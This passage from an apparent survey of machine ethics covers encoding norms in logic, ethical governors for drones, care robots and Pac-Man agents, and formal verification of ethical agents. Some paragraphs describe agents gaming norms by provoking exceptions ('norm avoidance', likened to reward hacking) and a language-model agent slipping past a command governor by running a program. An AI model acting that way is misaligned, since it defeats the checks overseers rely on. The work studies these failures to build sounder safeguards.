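Testing the answers on cases avoids the first problem, but it moves some of the interpretation into the description of the case. In one of Cristani and colleagues' cases, Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after years of mistreatment. To get from the story to life imprisonment, a coder wrote a rule that buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto amount to premeditation. A criminal court would have to decide whether they do, but the coder assumed it. The coders reached contradictory conclusions about this case. One argued that the mistreatment was provocation, which could offset the use of poison but not the premeditation.

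The third test is to translate the formulas back into ordinary language and ask a lawyer whether the result is right. Something like it is needed because, as Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos note in work on the General Data Protection Regulation, legal experts have to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. The weakness of this test is that omissions are hard to spot. "The company may close a complaint if the customer consents" sounds like a correct account of the clause, and a busy lawyer may not notice that it leaves out the ban on closing a complaint without consent. If a language model does the translating, it may even add the missing "only", because such sentences usually include it.

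| Problem | Matching a reference | Answers on cases | Translating back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default prohibition is missing. | found, if the reference has it | found, if some case falls under no exception | easy to overlook |
| Two coders split the same norm differently. | counts as an error | no effect | little effect |
| The coder and the tester share a misreading. | missed | missed | a fresh reader may find it |

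Syntax and consistency checks, like those Farjami and colleagues run before each proof, are useful but do not test whether the formulas are faithful to the written norms. The rules without t1, for example, are well formed and consistent.

Automatic tests can at least help identify the rules that need attention. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 formalised provisions from two Texas codes, one on transportation and one on parks and wildlife. Rules that failed a test of logical equivalence also drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning, as measured by software that checks whether one sentence implies another. The results of the two measures therefore tend to agree, although both could miss the same error.

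A better use of a theorem prover would be to search for a case on which two independent encodings disagree. For the rental right, it would find the case of a work that may or may not be a computer program. A lawyer could decide that case without reading the formulas. The search works even when there are too many cases to enumerate. Four exceptions that may or may not apply give only 16 combinations, but 69 atoms give more than 10²⁰. The search would not find errors that both encodings share, so the two coders should not work from the same list of rules or use the same language model.

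### Norms without a court

Usually, nobody has the authority to settle what a moral norm means. Alcaraz quotes the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman's remark that people who oppose each other over a decision are arguing about which rule applies and what ends to pursue, not making an error of logic or calculation. If two encodings of "respect the patient's privacy" give different verdicts, the cause might be a bad translation or a moral disagreement, and comparing the formulas will not show which.

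Some moral norms have an author. If a hospital's ethics committee wrote the care robot's rules, the committee can say whether the rule on erasure was meant to cover the dead patient's voice recording. It can also draft the formulas and the text together, as some governments are trying to do with legislation. The formulas are then part of the norm, so there is no earlier text for them to misrepresent. The norm could still be a bad one, as a statute could.

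Where a norm has no author, an experiment could help show whether people's encodings of it differ because of mistranslation or moral disagreement. Several people would each write down how they understand the norm and then encode it. A theorem prover would look for cases on which their encodings differ. Each person would judge those cases before seeing what their own formulas imply, since someone who has just seen a formal verdict may defend it merely because the software produced it. If someone's judgment contradicts their formulas, the translation is probably at fault, unless they have changed their mind. If everybody's judgment agrees with their own formulas, the translations are faithful and the people disagree about morality.

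None of the legal coding studies separates the two in this way, though trying it would take little time. Three people encoded four sections of the Copyright Act in at most 7.5 hours each, and most moral principles are shorter. If the translations were faithful and the verdicts still differed, better language models would not make the verdicts agree. The hospital would have to decide whose understanding of privacy the robot should follow, and record that choice.

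## Do machines with a rule-based governor behave as the rules say?

Once a hospital has recorded what its norms mean, its robot still has to follow them. Even if the robot's ethical governor, the component that stops forbidden actions, applies every rule correctly, the robot may still do harm, for instance because a camera missed somebody or the check took too long.

### A governor for armed drones

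Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented an ethical governor for armed drones in 2009. Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that researchers generally regard it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It is named after the governor James Watt used to keep a steam engine within set limits, as Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*.

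The governor sits between the drone's controller and its weapons, and works as follows:

1. The controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the designated zone". It goes on only if the drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It retrieves the constraints in force. Some come from the laws of war, and others from the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders for a particular mission.
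4. It tests the prohibitions. If the facts match any of them, it suppresses the attack.
5. It tests the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it suppresses the attack.
6. It looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without violating a prohibition. It then compares the expected damage with a limit that depends on the target's military importance.
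7. It either permits the attack in this form or suppresses it and reports which constraint was responsible.

Step 5 means that an attack has to be obligatory, and being permitted is not enough.

The governor stores each constraint as a record with seven fields. This one protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | prohibition |
| Origin | laws of war |
| Active | yes |
| Brief description | a ban on attacks near cultural property |
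| Full description | the legal text, which covers buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Classification | blank in this example; the governor uses it to apply constraints class by class |
| Logical form | the drone has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

The formula contains no deontic operator. Instead, the "type" field determines what the program does when the formula is true. Arkin and his co-authors consider this sufficient because military law is fairly clear about what it requires and forbids, and they think deontic logic would suit healthcare better. The governor tests each norm separately and does not derive new norms from old ones.

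Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral at a cemetery inside a zone where the drone could attack. The governor suppressed the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. One obligation required attacking the convoy, and no prohibition applied. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. This decision followed its rules, because the mission was at level 2 on a five-level scale of military necessity, which allows low collateral damage.

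However, the rules are less strict than they sound, because the program minimises harm only among the release points for one weapon and does not compare all of its options. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable release point. It found one for the bomb, so it never checked whether a missile would have spared the taxi. In the group's made-up weapon data, the bomb endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet and the missile within 20 feet, though the missile is also much less likely to destroy a convoy.

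Neither scenario tested whether the drone could tell a funeral from a military gathering, because the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing technology could not identify targets accurately enough in most situations, although they expected machines to surpass people eventually.

Arkin later adapted the design with Jaeeun Shim to help people with Parkinson's disease. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss non-verbal cues and may come to stigmatise them. This governor monitors the conversation for signs such as raised voices, then uses rules to choose a remark or gesture. Dennis and Fisher point out that it intervenes itself, but only when an ethical consideration prompts it to, whereas the military version only restrains another component. The rules for Parkinson's care require much more interpretation than the ban on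 attacking hospitals, because a raised voice can express anger or simply mean that somebody is hard of hearing.

### Who controls the governor?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias criticizes the comparison with the steam engine. An engine's owner wants its governor to work, but an army wants to win, and a working ethical governor may stop it from attacking. Matthias concludes that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. He also objects that treating morality as the correction of deviations from a reference value, like an engine's set speed, leaves out conscience and dissent.

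He gave further reasons in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). The rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin cites, protected civilian objects but also made enemy aircraft legitimate targets in enemy airspace. On Matthias's reading, the second rule covers airliners and contradicts the first. This objection to the governor is weak because the governor tests prohibitions before obligations, so a ban on attacking civilian aircraft would prevail if the drone recognised an airliner.

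His point about interests is harder to answer. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, and outsiders cannot read the code. Impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so the officials have a motive to write partial ones.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* predates the 2011 critique but contains material for a reply to it. In their design, an operator must read every obligation that could authorise lethal force and accept each one by ticking a box. Only a human can override a prohibition, and whoever does so must accept responsibility. They also say a robot should refuse an unlawful order.

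These measures help establish who is to blame for an attack. They do not remove the conflict of interest, because the same army writes the constraints, trains the operators and decides on overrides. The robot can refuse only orders that violate its constraints, while a soldier can also object to the constraints themselves.

Matthias thinks anyone serious about moral robots would have to publish the code and let independent third parties build the moral component, and he does not believe these conditions are met in reality. The problem is milder in civilian institutions. A hospital might write its robot's rules to avoid lawsuits even if other rules would serve patients better, but a regulator could inspect the rules.

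### Robots that predict harm

A governor that only blocks actions cannot make a robot go and help somebody. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot, A, that could go and help a second robot, H, which stood in for a person. Both moved around a 220 by 180 cm arena with a 60 cm square "hole" that existed only in software. H could not detect the hole, but it turned away from obstacles, so A could save it by driving into its path.

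Every half second, A ran what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine:

1. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions and headings of the robots.
2. A simulator on a nearby laptop predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 moves that A could make, on the assumption that H would continue in a straight line.
3. The program estimated the danger to each robot and chose a move.

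They illustrate the choice with four moves, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the moves are equally safe for the person, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move least dangerous for the person. Here that is "ahead and right", which causes a slow collision but keeps the person out of the hole.

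On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. With one other robot heading for the hole, A rescued it every time. Winfield and colleagues then sent two robots, H and H2, towards the hole at once from the same distance. They report that A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%, which corresponds to these counts:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| One | 16 |
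| Both | 3 |

The successes were largely luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the program sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A went to help that one. When nothing broke the tie, A tried to save both and could end up saving neither. Winfield (2025) describes a run in which A could easily have reached H2 but dithered until both robots had fallen in. A dithered because it could change its decision every half second.

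Winfield and colleagues chose not to give A a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule needs an ethical justification. That is a good reason not to let an engineer decide whose life matters more, but A could have picked one at random and kept to its choice. This would have favoured neither and would probably have saved more of them. A rule about single moves does not guarantee a good sequence of moves, since each of A's half-second decisions could be as good as any alternative under the rule even though together they saved nobody.

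The rescues also depended on H's behaviour. H always turned away from an obstacle, while a person might stop, step around the robot or trip over it.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested a governor on an agent that had already learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze, gains points for eating food pellets and loses if a ghost catches him. After he eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating ghosts.

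The supervisor represents the norm "Do not eat ghosts" in defeasible deontic logic. The agent cannot follow this norm directly, because its only actions are to stop or to move in one of four directions, so further rules define which moves count as eating a ghost. Moving north, for example, counts if the ghost is scared and could be in the cell to the north after the move. At each turn, a theorem prover removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the remaining move it rates highest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor chooses based on the number of rules each move would comply with minus the number it would violate.

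Neufeld and colleagues used two trained agents. The "hungry" one had learned to hunt scared ghosts, and the "safe" one to avoid all ghosts. Each combination played 100 games:

| Agent | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 87 | 1,503.5 | 170 |
| Hungry | eat no ghosts | 92 | 1,211.7 | 0 |
| Hungry | do not eat the blue ghost | 94 | 1,413.8 | 1 blue, 79 orange |
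| Hungry | as above, and stay out of danger spots | 87 | 1,336.2 | 0 blue, 88 orange |
| Safe | none | 88 | 1,189.4 | 5 |
| Safe | eat no ghosts | 89 | 1,193.4 | 3 |

The hungry agent scored 292 fewer points per game under the vegan norm. Without supervision, it had earned about 340 points per game from eating ghosts, so the loss comes from the norm rather than worse play.

The supervisor saves a report of each violation, and these reports showed two kinds of problem. Sometimes Pac-Man was trapped and had no permitted move. At other times, he ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to doing wrong without being able to recognise it. They identified four places in the maze where such violations could occur and added a norm against entering them.

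The new norm reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from one to none, which could easily be chance. Even 100 games without a violation are compatible with a true rate of about three violations per 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues expected fairly regular violations in the vegan version, because two ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them, but the hungry agent happened to commit none in its 100 games.

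*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* describes a version of the supervisor with a different reasoner and evaluates it over 1,000 games with the same initial state. This version also forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run into him and be eaten, but he may still eat a ghost.

### Building the norms into training

A supervisor that filters an agent's moves does not change the agent's preferences. The hungry agent still steers towards scared ghosts until the supervisor stops it at the last moment. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore used the supervisor during training, to decide which actions to punish. The tests used a miniature maze with one ghost because the simpler learning method could not handle the full game.

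The choice between punishing violations and rewarding compliance matters for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the care robot earned a reward for erasing data it had processed unlawfully, it could increase its reward by processing more data unlawfully and then erasing it. A penalty for each violation creates no such incentive. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violations. They applied it to case studies with contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and norms about time.

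Exceptions to a norm can also give an agent an incentive to trigger them. Alcaraz, whose thesis builds on this work, trains agents under the supervision of the arguing advisors that decide whether a norm applies. He found that an agent can learn to game the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For example, if a robot earns points for keeping data and may keep them whenever a legal claim depends on them, it could learn to provoke legal claims, which would defeat the purpose of the rule about erasure without breaking it.

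Alcaraz compares norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what its designers wanted. His tests check whether the agent itself or an outside event cancelled the norm. This distinction is sensible, because a robot that keeps data after a patient has sued has done nothing wrong. Counting violations cannot detect norm avoidance, because the agent commits none.

### Filtering, training and planning

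A third approach applies the norms to whole plans. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft. In an emergency, a planner proposes several routes and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or a rule of the air. ETHAN ranks the principles by importance in the current context and picks the least bad plan.

| Approach | What the norms change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
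|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | the moves available now | Engineers can change a norm without retraining the agent. | The agent can walk into a situation with no permitted move. |
| Training | the agent's preferences | The agent can learn to avoid trouble in advance. | Nothing guarantees compliance, and the agent may exploit exceptions. |
| Planning | the choice among whole courses of action | The robot can accept a small violation now to prevent a worse one later. | A wrong prediction or a missing plan leads to a bad choice. |

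Combining filtering and training makes sense because training reduces how often the filter has to intervene, and the filter catches violations that remain after training. But the filter should not hide violations from the agent during training, because the agent may then not learn to avoid them, as in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's coin experiments.

A system that chooses among plans also needs good plans. In a later version of Winfield's experiment, which used humanoid robots, the underlying controller generated only a limited number of options for the ethical layer to evaluate. Dennis and Fisher point out that the controller must therefore have been using ethical considerations implicitly. If the controller never generates the option of standing between a person and a hole, the ethical layer cannot select that option. Dennis and Fisher report that the Bristol researchers wanted the ethical layer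 to request more options when the existing ones were not good enough.

### Agents that issue commands

An agent built on a language model often acts by sending commands to other software, for instance to delete a file or send an email. A governor can check each command before it runs. Some rules are easier to apply here than in a robot's surroundings, because command names and email addresses are exact and don't have to be inferred from camera images. For example, a governor can apply the rule "Do not send email outside the hospital" by checking the recipient's address.

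Rules about content are harder to enforce. To enforce "do not disclose a patient's record", the governor has to recognise the record even if the agent has summarised or translated it. A language model that produces the facts for the governor may also use different names for the same fact, as the models that translated the telecommunications code did, and a rule may then never apply. The agent might also write a program that sends the email, so that the governor receives only a command to run a program.

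A fair test of a rule-based governor would count the harmless commands it blocks as well as the harmful ones it lets through, because a governor that blocks every command prevents all violations but also stops the agent from doing any work.

### Separating the causes of failure

In a simulation, engineers can trace a failure by removing one possible source of error at a time. They first give the governor correct facts. If the harm no longer occurs, faulty perception caused it. If it still occurs, they replace the governor's predictions with what actually happens next, and then pause the simulation while the governor decides, to rule out delay. If the harm still occurs after these changes, the cause is the rules or the method of choosing an action, unless no harmless action was available.

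Most of the failures in these experiments have an identifiable cause:

| What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The drone's bomb might kill the people in the taxi. | The rules permit it. |
| Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in one move. | No rule covers a move that itself makes the ghost edible. |
| Two ghosts trapped Pac-Man. | The supervisor looks only one move ahead. |
| Robot A dithered while H and H2 fell into the hole. | It reconsidered every half second and had no way to keep to a choice. |

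In the second case, the supervisor had the positions of the pellet and the ghost, so the failure was not one of perception. A rule that treats nearby ghosts as scared whenever a move would eat a power pellet should prevent this failure.

The experimenters gave the machines accurate information, so none of the four is a failure of perception. The drone's scenario included the facts, a tracking system located the robots, and the game supplied the ghosts' coordinates. Dennis and Fisher find that systems across the field likewise either use very simple methods to turn observations into statements that rules can use, or receive those statements ready-made.

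Perception errors are likely to cause many more failures outside the laboratory. If a drone fails to recognise one hospital in 20, even a perfect rule against attacking hospitals will not protect that one. Arkin's design attaches a degree of certainty to each identification and compares it with a threshold that someone sets before the mission. Lowering the threshold changes what the drone attacks without changing any constraint, so an auditor who reads only the constraints would not notice.

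The time available for reasoning also varies. The governor for Parkinson's care can take longer than robot A, which has to act before somebody falls. A theorem prover may therefore be fast enough for Parkinson's care but too slow for robot A.

### What field evidence would have to show

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts, one of them their own, that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. Most other work was theoretical or used simulations. Neufeld's later experiments with Pac-Man and Alcaraz's with taxis were also simulations. These experiments do not show how often a governor in daily use blocks the wrong action, how often staff override it, or whether fewer people come to harm.

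A low count of violations does not show that the governor prevented any. In 100 games, the safe Pac-Man ate five ghosts without a supervisor and three with a supervisor, so almost all of its good behaviour came from its training. A field study needs to compare the same robot with and without the governor, and the comparison has to be large if harm is rare. To detect a fall from one harmful decision in 1,000 to one in 2,000 by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 47,000 decisions in each group.

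A hospital could first run the governor without letting it block anything, recording which actions it would have blocked while staff supervise the robot as before. Nurses could then judge a sample of its decisions to block and to allow. This would reveal many mistakes in perception and in the rules without exposing patients to an untested governor. It would not show what the robot does when an action is blocked and its controller has to find another plan.

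## What does a proof about an ethical rule show about real behaviour?

Formal verification means proving that a program, or a mathematical model of it, has a stated property in every situation the model includes. It aims to cover rare situations in advance, whereas a trial on a hospital ward covers only those that arise while it runs.

### Model checking on a small program

Suppose the care robot also hands out a drug, and must not give it to anyone whose record carries an allergy flag. Its program has two steps:

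1. Read the record. If there is a flag, refuse and stop. Otherwise, fetch the drug.
2. Give the drug and stop.

A nurse may add a flag at any moment before the robot stops. A state of this system consists of the robot's position in the program and whether the flag is there. The model checker begins with the possible starting states, 1 and 2, and follows every possible move until it finds no new states:

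| State | The robot | Flag | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is about to read the record | no | 2, 3 |
| 2 | is about to read the record | yes | 4 |
| 3 | has fetched the drug | no | 5, 6 |
| 4 | has refused | yes | none |
| 5 | has fetched the drug | yes | 7 |
| 6 | has given the drug | no | none |
| 7 | has given the drug | yes | none |

State 7 breaks the rule, and the checker outputs the steps that lead there. The robot reads a clean record, the nurse adds a flag while the robot is fetching the drug, and the robot gives it anyway. The robot would have passed two obvious tests, one with a flag from the start and one with no flag at all. If the robot reads the record again just before giving the drug, state 5 leads to state 4 and state 7 can no longer be reached. Searching the remaining six states then proves that the model never breaks the rule. The proof assumes that nothing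 can happen between the second reading and the giving, which is true of the model but only roughly true of a real robot, whose arm takes time to move.

Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, where □ means "always" (not "necessarily", as in Kanger's logic) and ◇ means "eventually". For agents, they add B, which means "the agent believes". The rule becomes □(B flag → ¬give).

Much of the work on ethical agents uses AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a checker for BDI agents, which are programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) stresses that AJPF can check the same code the agent will run, and does so offline, so it doesn't slow the agent in operation. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) acknowledges that this checking is typically much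 slower than checking an abstract model.

### The aircraft that picks the least bad plan

ETHAN, the system that ranks an unmanned aircraft's emergency plans by the principles they violate, began as a prototype by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Each ethical concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a worse violation. When the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site, a planner offers three options:

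| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4 (critical infrastructure), 3 (objects on the ground), 2 (low-flying rule), 1 (own aircraft) |
| Field with people | 5 (people), 2 (low-flying rule) |
| Empty public road | 4 (critical infrastructure), 2 (low-flying rule) |

The agent compares the worst violations first, which eliminates the field with people. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

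The proofs concern another scenario, in which an intruder approaches head on and keeps coming after the aircraft has turned right, as the rules of the air require. The remaining plans are to turn left (which breaks the rule about turning right), to return to base (which risks hitting an aircraft), or to make an emergency landing (which risks hitting an aircraft or objects on the ground and breaks the low-flying rule). In the model, the intruder may appear or vanish at any point. Dennis and colleagues proved four theorems, each in under half a minute over 54 states. Whenever the agent believes that its selected plan violates the concern on the left, it also believes that every untried plan violates at least one concern on the right:

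| The selected plan violates | Every untried plan violates at least one of |
|---|---|
| the turn-right rule | turn-right rule, low-flying rule, ground objects, aircraft |
| the low-flying rule | low-flying rule, ground objects, aircraft |
| "do not hit objects on the ground" | ground objects, aircraft |
| "do not hit aircraft" | aircraft |

These theorems are weaker than the claim that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. An agent that preferred the emergency landing to returning to base would satisfy all four, even though the landing has the same worst violation as returning to base, plus two others. Dennis and colleagues say that proving further properties of the same kind can establish the stronger claim.

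The fuller study by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016), *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, defines an ethical policy as a finite set of principles, ranked with ties allowed. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, summarise its central result as showing that if the agent selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available options are worse. They report that the study also checked particular scenarios, such as an emergency landing in which any combination of four sites could be available. The checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field.

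The results depend on the planner labelling every plan with all the principles it would violate, and in the 2013 prototype the planner was a hard-coded stand-in. The prototype was also built on the assumptions that the designers know every context in advance, that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, and that its normal plans are already ethical. A violation counts the same however severe it is.

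### A verified module in a walking robot

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) combined a proof with physical trials. They put two small humanoid robots, one standing in for a person, in an arena with a dangerous object and a safe one. As in Winfield's earlier robots, a simulator predicts the outcome of each task the other robot could carry out. A decision module then compares the tasks by Asimov's three laws, which the researchers chose as a familiar test code but do not recommend. The person's distance from danger comes first, then any objective the person has ordered, then the robot's own safety.

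They proved three properties. Suppose the module has chosen task 1 when task 2 was also available:

- **First law.** Either task 1 does not put the person in significant danger, or task 2 puts the person in greater danger.
- **Second law.** If task 1 leaves the robot further from the ordered objective than task 2 would, then task 2 puts the person in more danger.
- **Third law.** If task 1 puts the robot in more danger than task 2 would, then task 2 leaves the robot much further from its objective or the person much closer to danger.

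The cost of the proof rises steeply with the number of tasks:

| Tasks to choose from | Are comparisons assumed to be transitive? | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | no | too many to finish | stopped after a week |
| 3 | yes | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without transitivity, the checker quickly found a case in which the module chose nothing, because the comparisons formed a circle and no task was best. When the comparisons were transitive, the checker proved that the module always chooses a task.

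The proof does not establish that the module's inputs are correct. The checker tried every possible answer to questions such as "which task keeps the person safer?", so the theorems hold even when the simulator's answers are wrong. They also hold whatever distance counts as dangerous. Most of the trials used 1.5 metres, but changing this to ten centimetres would not affect the proof.

In the trials the robot obeyed orders, protected itself and intercepted the "person" as the laws require. During a rescue, the simulator misjudged travel times and the robot arrived from the side, but it succeeded by replanning about once a second. The "person" walked at two centimetres per second, half the robot's speed. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial per experiment, so there is no success rate to compare with the proof. The robot chose among five tasks in the rescue, while the proof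 covers three. Since the module compares tasks in pairs, a pen-and-paper argument could probably extend the proof to five.

### What proof adds to testing

The best evidence that verification catches mistakes people miss is the case of a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Dennis and Fisher describe a reasoner for the home based on the doctrine of double effect. In their example, there is a fire and it is dark. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10.

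The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate people, for a total of 9. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on, so turning on the lights counted as a forbidden means and the house did not evacuate anybody. The model looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. Trying to prove that the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night, reveals the problem.

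The repair they favour treats electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on. Electricity use then no longer causes anyone to escape, so the evacuation becomes permissible. The verdict changes because someone has redrawn the causal diagram, even though nothing in the house has changed. This is a reason to prove properties about outcomes people care about, as well as about faithful adherence to a theory.

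Proponents also want to be able to trace a failure to its cause. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's executive decisions to symbolic components so that engineers can verify them. Bremner and colleagues' robot logs its beliefs, the rules it applies and the results of its comparisons. If it harms someone, investigators can compare the logged beliefs with the facts. False beliefs suggest a fault in the sensors or the simulator. If the beliefs were true, the fault lies in the rule, in the robot's movements, or in a difference between the installed program and the verified one. Finding the technical fault does not settle who is to blame, since a manufacturer may have known that the sensors were poor.

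### A proof is about a model

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer attacked the idea of proving programs correct. One can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and its behaviour depends on causal facts that no deduction from axioms can establish. A proof about the machine therefore relies on premises about hardware, which need evidence.

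Researchers who verify ethical agents largely accept this. In a 2015 talk, Fisher said that verifying an agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* includes the property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor can satisfy this property by wrongly believing it has reached its goal when it is in a different room.

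A proof about a decision rule leaves at least five links open:

| Link | What the proof takes for granted | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The norm | The formula expresses what people want. | The designer reverses a ranking. |
| Beliefs | The agent's information is true and complete. | The planner leaves a principle off a plan's label. |
| Sensors | They report what is there. | A scanner misses an allergy. |
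| Actuators | The machine does what the program orders. | A walking robot falls over. |
| Learned components | They behave in use as they do in the model. | A classifier mistakes somebody lying down for furniture. |

A norm can be encoded wrongly even when its meaning is undisputed. The 2013 paper on ETHAN includes a scenario in which an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The text gives damaging the aircraft rank 1 and hitting a manned aircraft rank 4, but the printed program reverses these ranks. An agent using the printed ranks would steer into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed. The paper reports that the agent turned left instead, so the mistake is probably only in the printed listing.

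Bremner and colleagues' formulas contain similar slips. The one printed for the third law swaps the danger to the robot with the danger to the person. All three formulas call the chosen task "current_plan", but the program's rules record it as "current_task". Read literally, all three are trivially true, because the agent never has a belief about "current_plan" and so the "if" part is never satisfied. An engineer can guard against this by using the checker to test whether the "if" part can ever be true, and by breaking the program on purpose to see whether the proof fails.

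Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) make the most direct comparison between a model and machines in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They rebuilt Winfield's experiment, which had two "people" and a hole, as a new program on a five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this person had fallen in. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and one of the people.

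In the grid model, the first person never fell, so the robot saved at least one person in every run. The physical robots did so in about 58% of runs. The modelled robot could cross several squares in one move, and its first move always took it to the same corner, from which it could reach the first person. Neither was true of the physical robots. The theorems about the grid are correct, but a rescue rate predicted from them would have been far too high.

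### Ten wrong doses

How far real behaviour differs from what was proved depends on the least reliable part of the system. Suppose a checker has proved that the care robot never gives the drug to a patient flagged as allergic, and the robot gives it to everybody else. If the robot handles 10,000 doses, 5% of them for allergic patients, and its sensor misses 2% of allergies, it will give about 10 doses to allergic patients even though the proof is correct.

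1. Allergic patients account for 500 doses (10,000 × 0.05).
2. The sensor flags 490 of these cases and misses 10 (500 × 0.02).
3. The robot withholds the drug in the 490 flagged cases, as the proof guarantees.
4. It gives the drug in the other 10.

All ten wrong doses are consistent with the theorem, because in each case the robot did not believe that the patient was allergic. The proof is still useful, because an unverified program that ignored one flag in 50 would give about ten more wrong doses. But once the rule is proved, further work on it cannot reduce errors, while halving the sensor's miss rate would prevent five of the ten.

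A robot that flags everybody and never gives the drug would also satisfy the theorem. A proof that bad things never happen therefore needs to be paired with a proof that good things eventually happen, such as the proof that Bremner and colleagues' module always settles on a task.

### Proofs with their assumptions attached

One reply to Fetzer is to make the premises explicit and assign each to a component. In an assume-guarantee proof, engineers show that each part delivers its guarantee as long as its assumption holds, and then chain the parts together:

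- Sensor: if the patient is allergic, the record has a flag.
- Decision rule: if the record has a flag, the program orders no drug.
- Dispenser: if the program orders no drug, none comes out.

It follows that an allergic patient receives no drug. The reasoning is valid, but the sensor's guarantee is false in 2% of cases, so engineers can replace it with a probability. If the dispenser also releases the drug against orders once in 1,000 times, the chance that something fails for an allergic patient is at most 0.02 + 0 + 0.001 = 0.021, whether or not the failures are independent. For 500 allergic patients, that is at most 10.5 wrong doses on average, which is a weaker claim than "never" but one a hospital can use.

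The 2% figure has to come from tests. If the sensor missed 10 allergies among 500 allergic patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%, which means 5 to 18 wrong doses. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) applies this approach to an unmanned aircraft, using a model checker that computes probabilities. It models the whole agent, whereas earlier work verified decision-making in isolation. Its numbers come from small simulations, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those simulations are.

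Another reply is to test the assumptions while the machine is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions once, and software turns them into both the environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor. If the monitor detects a violation, it signals that the robot has left the conditions the proof covers.

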